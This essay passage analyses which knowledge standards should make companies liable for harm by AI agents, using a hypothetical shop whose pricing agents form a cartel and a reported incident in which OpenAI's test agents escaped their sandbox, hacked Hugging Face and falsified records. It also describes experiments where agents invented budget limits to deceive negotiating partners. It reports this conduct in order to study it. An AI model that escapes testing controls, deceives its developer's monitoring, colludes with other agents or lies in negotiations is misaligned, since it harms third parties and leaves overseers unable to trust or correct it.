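The American duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died from eating ice cream contaminated with listeria. The manufacturer argued that its managers dealt with food-safety rules, but its board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed.

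By analogy, the board of a company that develops AI agents should have a way of hearing when the agents escape a test. Directors who make an honest but poor attempt to set one up are still not liable, since a shareholder has to prove bad faith. Any damages go to the company, so a victim like Hugging Face would get nothing. The incentive problem can also reappear inside the company, because a director who ignores a warning may be liable, so a cautious board might prefer a system that passes on few warnings.

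The British offense gives companies the clearest reward for looking. Since September 2025, a large organization commits a crime if an employee or another person acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, regardless of what its managers knew. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. The senior-manager rule has no such defense. However, the British offense doesn't cover price-fixing or hacking. It also applies only if a person committed the fraud, and an AI agent doesn't count as a person.

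A conviction under the older offense of failing to prevent bribery shows that weak procedures may not be enough. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, discovered that its staff had paid bribes and reported the bribes to the police, but was prosecuted anyway. It argued that its general policies on honesty were adequate for a business of its size, but a jury convicted it in 2018.

Cartel leniency offers more certainty. The European Commission and the US Justice Department both offer immunity to the first cartel member to report the cartel and meet their conditions. In the United States, a company that obtains leniency and helps the victims with their lawsuit owes only the actual loss on its own sales. For the shop, that would be 120,000 rather than at least 360,000. Only one company can be first, so the shop also has to worry that its rival will find the messages sooner. This gives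 it a reason to look even though the agreement is profitable.

The shop might not qualify, because leniency is for companies that have committed an offense, and it is unclear whether two agents can commit one without any person knowing. The American program also requires a company to report promptly after discovering the cartel, but discovery counts only once its board or lawyers hear of it. If the engineer read the agreement on day 20 and the lawyers heard about it on day 60, the company would be treated as discovering it on day 60. This gives the company little reason to get bad news to its board or lawyers quickly. Leniency is also of little use against hacking by a single company's agents, because no other company is competing to report it first.

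### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", though only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026. All three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused no such harm.

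The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later found that agents had falsified some of their records, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive.

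KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

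The state reached the same result. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

SB 53 can also discourage looking. Its 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that never discovers an incident has nothing to report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only on assessments it has made, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to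 do them badly or not at all. They recommend minimum requirements and suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports so that they don't suffer for finding problems.

OpenAI's experience illustrates that drawback. It disclosed its role in the attack on July 21, although in the state's view the law didn't require it to. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that by November the company faced several subpoenas and a California lawsuit blaming the attack on its lack of safeguards. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that other developers' silence didn't mean they had none. Other developers could conclude that silence is safer. But OpenAI may not have had much choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had already found the address of its package server.

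In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change makes commercial sense because a company that has already disclosed its failures loses less if its competitors have to disclose theirs.

### Was the warning obvious at the time?

Once harm has happened, a court may have to decide whether an earlier warning should have been enough. People tend to judge the response to such warnings too harshly in hindsight. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked participants about a city's precautions against flooding. Three-quarters of those deciding before any flood thought one was too unlikely to justify further precautions. A majority of those who saw similar evidence after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to take them. An attempt to correct the bias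 made no significant difference.

OpenAI could make this argument about the June 27 alert. Nobody could have written the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) in June, because it relies on knowledge of the later breach. Developers also have many incidents to sort through. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentions an account that puts the number of similar incidents at several labs in the tens of thousands. In the earlier monitoring example, only about 8% of alerts were real, but after an accident any of those could look like an obvious warning. A company with no monitor would have no such alerts for a claimant to find, so judging alerts in hindsight can also penalize companies for looking.

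Hindsight bias is a good defense for an engineer who dismissed one unremarkable alert. It is a weaker defense for the responders on June 27, because they had already confirmed that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. Hindsight could still distort a judgment about how dangerous that activity seemed during a hacking test.

A court can reduce the problem by examining how the company handled alerts in general. It could ask how many alerts each engineer had to review, what share the company investigated, and who heard about the confirmed ones. The company made those decisions before anyone knew which alert would matter. A company without a monitor would also have to explain why, so it wouldn't gain by having no alerts.

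A trend can also be a warning, even when no single alert is. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. But it found this afterward, using its improved monitors, so the finding doesn't show that OpenAI could have seen the trend in June.

Investigators could test whether criticism of OpenAI's response depends on hindsight. They could give security experts a set of OpenAI's alerts from June, with identifying details removed, and ask which ones justified stopping a run, without telling them which alert preceded the attack. If most of the experts chose the June 27 alert, OpenAI could hardly blame hindsight for the criticism.

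## Which knowledge standard should apply to which harm?

The invented shop overcharged its customers by 2,000 a day for 60 days. The amount it should answer for depends on which knowledge standard applies. The table shows the total overcharge from the date the shop would meet each standard.

| Standard | When the shop meets it | Overcharge from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or vicarious liability | Day 0, when the agents agree on the price | 120,000 |
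| Constructive knowledge, if a reasonable shop would review messages weekly | Day 7 | 106,000 |
| Actual knowledge, if the engineer read an alert quoting the agreement and her knowledge counts as the shop's | Day 20 | 80,000 |
| Actual knowledge of senior managers | Day 60 | 0 |

These figures only illustrate the standards, and courts calculate cartel damages differently. A court would first decide whether the shop took part in an unlawful agreement, and for how long. It would then estimate what customers lost, and an American court would triple the result.

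The date recklessness begins depends on when, if ever, someone at the shop became aware of the risk. If the owner had read that her agent's model formed cartels and used it anyway without precautions, she was reckless from the start, and the figure is 120,000. If nobody at the shop ever considered the risk, the shop was never reckless. Recklessness can therefore produce a larger figure than constructive knowledge, even though it is harder to prove.

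Strict liability adds only 14,000 to the weekly-review figure because the agreement lasted much longer than a week. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, was over within six days of the first message on the agents' board. Strict liability would cover all of the harm from that attack, but a weekly review might have come too late to prevent any of it.

### What the rule is supposed to achieve

Kolt's two main reasons for making companies pay for unsafe agents are to compensate victims and to make the companies more careful. Compensating victims often conflicts with basing liability on blame. The shop's customers lost 120,000 whatever anyone there knew, which favors liability without fault. But an owner who had no idea what her agent was doing is much less to blame than one who read the messages and kept the money.

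Deterrence is a reason to prefer rules under which a company can save money by checking what its agents are doing. It is a weaker reason to make companies pay for harm that no affordable precaution would have prevented, because they could respond only by using agents less. That would help the public only if those agents do more harm than good.

Precautions cost some deployers more than others. In the earlier example, reading a sample of messages cost 5,000 a year. If one sample covers a chain of 1,000 shops, each shop pays 5, while an independent shop pays the full 5,000. A court might therefore expect the independent shop to check only once a month, but its customers could then recover only 60,000 for the same loss. Kolt describes how strict rules can also backfire. If courts demanded more care from agents built for one field, large developers might avoid making them and leave the work to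 companies with less money, whose agents would be less safe.

It also matters who could have prevented the harm with the least expense or effort. Kolt would divide liability according to how well each company could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. Suppose testing a pricing agent for collusion costs 200,000, and 1,000 shops rent the agent. The developer can test it once, at a cost of 200 per shop, but a single shop could hardly afford the test. But the developer may not know who a shop's rivals are, while the shop's owner could block the rivals' email addresses in an hour. Both companies could then be liable, each for omitting the precaution it could more easily have taken.

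A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, describes a similar principle in British law on automated vehicles. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible for offenses that result from how the vehicle drives itself, and the law protects a user who has no effective control. A shop owner has more control than a passenger because she writes her agent's instructions and chooses its tools.

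### Liability without knowledge

If a sales manager had agreed to hold the price at 12, the shop would normally be held responsible. It seems wrong to hold the shop less responsible because software made the deal. Under ordinary agency law, a company is less likely to be liable for someone who works independently of its control. Kolt quotes a warning that applying this rule to AI would reward companies for failing to control their agents.

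Vicarious liability is difficult to apply because software can't commit a legal wrong. A court would have to ask whether the agent's act would have been wrongful if a person had done it. Ramakrishnan thinks this question is straightforward for deliberate wrongs such as fraud, where vicarious liability could also help victims who have no claim in negligence.

It works badly for carelessness. Suppose most competent doctors use the same diagnostic model. A court that compared the model's error rate with theirs would be comparing the model with itself, and could never find it negligent. Or suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The model might count as negligent if it made up the answer, but not if it took it from a database its developer had supplied. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer, rather than the model, took care.

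Employers are also liable only for what employees do within their jobs. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, an agent buying supplies for a party starts an unrelated conversation and defrauds a stranger. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for leaving the job to do something else. He would combine that rule with strict product liability, which suggests holding the developer liable rather than the user. The shop would struggle to argue that its agent's agreement was a frolic, since setting prices was the agent's job and the agreement raised the shop's profit.

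Strict liability avoids these comparisons, because the court needs to know only that the agent caused the harm. Ramakrishnan objects that general-purpose models also benefit people who never pay the developer. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help protect computers whose owners never used it. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may withhold abilities that would do more good than harm. The objection is much weaker for the shop, whose pricing agent benefits hardly anyone else.

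### Agents without intentions

Liability often depends on intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a company might escape liability by having software do something that a person would be liable for doing deliberately.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. A public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes by a politician, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk, as with a defective product, because it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot knew the list was false. More generally, they would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their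 actions. They would hold the people behind the programs to reasonable care, even where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human who did the same thing.

One argument is that the law requires proof of a person's mental state mainly to protect human freedom, which software doesn't have. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness: the sender was aware of a substantial risk that others would see the messages as threatening violence, and sent them anyway. Under a lower standard, fear of prosecution might discourage lawful speech.

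This is a good argument for making companies pay damages, but it is weaker when the defendant is a person. If prosecutors charged the shop's engineer, she could go to prison. The threat of prison for overlooking an alert could also discourage people from taking jobs reviewing alerts.

Under the proposal, the figure for the shop could be 106,000 or 120,000. A duty of reasonable care with weekly reviews gives 106,000. But Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. In the EU, a company can be liable for an employee's price agreement even if its managers knew nothing about it, so holding the shop to the same standard for its AI agent would give 120,000.

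Ayres and Balkin cite a bill that offers a compromise, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would replace proof of guilty knowledge with strict liability for violations of securities law, but a defendant could escape liability if it "took reasonable steps to prevent" the violation. Under a similar rule for pricing, the shop would have to prove that it took precautions. That seems fair, because the shop has records that its customers lack.

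### The phantom agent

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, Gervais and Nay use the word "phantom" because AI agents affect people's legal rights but can't be held responsible. They argue that courts don't need to decide whether an agent has a mind, because legal intent has never simply meant what someone was thinking. For example, a court enforced a contract against a man who claimed he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke, because his words and conduct reasonably suggested he was serious. Courts also attribute intentions to corporations.

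In the same way, a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a person or company. The agent wouldn't become a legal person. Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors:

- How much the agent did on its own initiative
- Whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- Whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
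- How difficult its behavior is to explain or reconstruct
- How risky the setting is, and whether it involves vulnerable people

The shop's agent negotiated on its own initiative and kept to the agreed price for 60 days. But customers didn't rely on its advice, its messages were easy to understand, and retail pricing is less dangerous than medicine. A law firm's analysis, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), cautions that the five factors are not yet a recognized legal test.

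Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a working web server despite faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched goals. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated software licenses in 100 sessions. They reached agreement every time and used deceptive tactics that their instructions hadn't mentioned, such as inventing budget limits. A company that lets an agent negotiate would therefore find it harder to call such deception unforeseeable. The experiments are weaker evidence about the shop, because they didn't test whether agents would collude against a third party.

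Ayres and Balkin disagree with the paper less than its citation of them suggests. The paper cites them as an example of denying that AI can have intentions and always looking for a responsible human, but they also want courts to ascribe intentions to software when necessary. Under both proposals, people or companies would pay.

A bigger problem is that the five factors don't settle what the company had to know. Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct could count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law. That flexibility is sensible, but a shop owner couldn't tell from five unweighted factors whether she owed 120,000 or nothing. Where fault is too hard to prove, they suggest mandatory insurance, shared compensation funds or making the business pay anyway. These measures would bring their approach close to liability without fault.

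### What reasonable monitoring would have revealed

A constructive standard can instead count a company as knowing what reasonable monitoring would have found. A company that monitored properly and found nothing would have a defense.

Ramakrishnan discusses *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), a New York case that applied a similar idea to an employee. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider, and the state's highest court upheld a claim against the bank for negligent supervision, even though the victim's loss was purely financial. The court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he was likely to commit fraud. By analogy, a shop whose agent has already proposed a price floor to one rival should expect the agent to approach others.

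Victims would still have to prove what a reasonable review would have uncovered, which is difficult if the company kept poor records. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse inferences against a company that controlled an agent but can't reconstruct what the agent did. For harm that begins and ends between two reasonable reviews, it makes more sense to ask what the company should have known when it started the agents.

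### What criminal law should require

Gervais and Nay would focus criminal liability on the decision to use an agent. Someone who knows that an agent may behave unpredictably, and releases it into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards, could be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. They also suggest endangerment offenses, which punish people for creating unjustified risks even when no harm results. But they think civil liability or regulation will often be more appropriate than prosecution.

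A recklessness standard ties punishment to a choice someone actually made. But it favors incurious people, since a person who never considers a risk can't consciously disregard it. Gervais and Nay respond that as evidence about agents accumulates, companies will find it harder to deny that they were aware of the danger. That is plausible for a developer that runs these tests itself, but much less convincing for a shop owner who has never heard of them. If courts treated her as aware because the results were public, they would be punishing negligence under the label of recklessness.

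The paper makes a similar mistake about willful blindness. It suggests that courts could infer guilt when a company deliberately declines to investigate how an opaque agent behaves under stress. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech*, the company must also have believed it highly probable that the fact it avoided learning was true. A company without that belief may still skip a test because the test is expensive or because the company honestly expects the agent to behave well.

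Requiring actual knowledge or willful blindness protects people from punishment for something they failed to notice. But it may also protect large companies, where junior staff see the warnings and senior managers make the decisions. This risk better justifies relaxing the standard for company fines than for prison sentences, because a company can pay a fine without anyone losing their freedom.

### Overcharges, intrusions and injuries

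Overcharging differs from most other harms because the deployer receives the money that its victims lose. The shop took in an extra 120,000. If it had to repay that amount even if no one proved that it knew, it would be roughly as well off as if it had priced honestly, apart from the sales it lost by charging more.

A payment beyond that is a penalty, which is easier to justify if the shop knew or should have known. Suppose the shop should have known after the first week, and it repaid the overcharge for that week and three times the overcharge after that. It would owe 14,000 plus 318,000, or 332,000. If tripling began only when the engineer read the alert, the total would be 280,000. But a shop without a monitor would then owe only the 120,000 it had gained, so it would have no financial reason to install one. Starting the penalty when the shop should have known avoids this problem.

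An intrusion usually brings the deployer no such gain, so strict liability would make it do more than give back a profit. Hugging Face would recover nothing under a standard based on actual knowledge of the harm, because OpenAI's staff apparently didn't connect their agents to the attack until it was over. A better standard is what OpenAI should have known when it restarted its tests on July 7, since that decision gave it a clear chance to prevent the attack.

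Strict liability is also defensible when a company deliberately tests hacking agents with their safeguards off. Like the owner of the reservoir in *Rylands*, the company creates an unusual danger for its own purposes. Strict liability is harder to justify if an ordinary coding agent strays into someone's database. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, so the owner's only loss is the money spent investigating the intrusions and improving security. American tort law offers no remedy for this loss, so courts would have to recognize a duty of care before the company's knowledge could matter.

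Suppose the agents directing two companies' forklifts in a shared warehouse agree to ignore a speed limit, and one forklift breaks a visiting driver's leg. The driver couldn't have protected himself, and the companies can insure against such a physical injury more easily than he can. These are strong reasons to compensate him without proof of what anyone knew. The companies could then argue between themselves, or with the developer, over who could most cheaply have installed a speed limiter that the agents couldn't override.

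### Damages, fines and prison

Damages move a loss from the victim to the company, while fines and prison also express blame. The table shows which standard would fit each position. Some entries extend a position to cases that its supporters don't discuss.

| Position | Damages for an overcharge | Damages for an intrusion | Damages for physical injury | Company fine | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
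| Liability without fault | No knowledge needed | No knowledge needed | No knowledge needed | No knowledge needed, perhaps with a defense for reasonable precautions | At least recklessness |
| Ayres and Balkin | Reasonable care, or no knowledge needed if an employer would be liable anyway | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, or strict liability where a human would face it | Reasonable care | Unclear, though their argument about freedom favors proof of a person's thoughts |
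| Gervais and Nay | The agent's conduct counts as the company's | Foreseeable risk, backed by insurance | Foreseeable risk, backed by insurance | Recklessness, if the fine is criminal | Recklessness |
| Reasonable monitoring | Should have known by the next review | Should have known when starting the agents | Should have known, with closer checks expected | Should have known | Constructive knowledge is not enough |
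| Recklessness | Only for damages meant to punish | Only for damages meant to punish | Only for damages meant to punish | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| Actual knowledge or willful blindness for crime | Left to civil law | Left to civil law | Left to civil law | Knowledge or willful blindness, if the fine is criminal | Knowledge or willful blindness, plus intent where the offense requires it |

The knowledge standard for company fines is the hardest to settle. A rule like the one in the securities bill seems a reasonable compromise, since a company could avoid the fine by proving that it took sensible precautions. That rule would be harder to adopt for cartels in the EU, because making companies prove their precautions might conflict with the presumption of innocence. The Court of Justice relied on that presumption in *Eturas* when it limited what authorities could infer from an unread message.

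The shop's engineer would not go to prison under any of these positions for clearing an alert unread at the end of a long shift. Even if she was willfully blind, a prosecutor would still have to prove that she joined the agreement.
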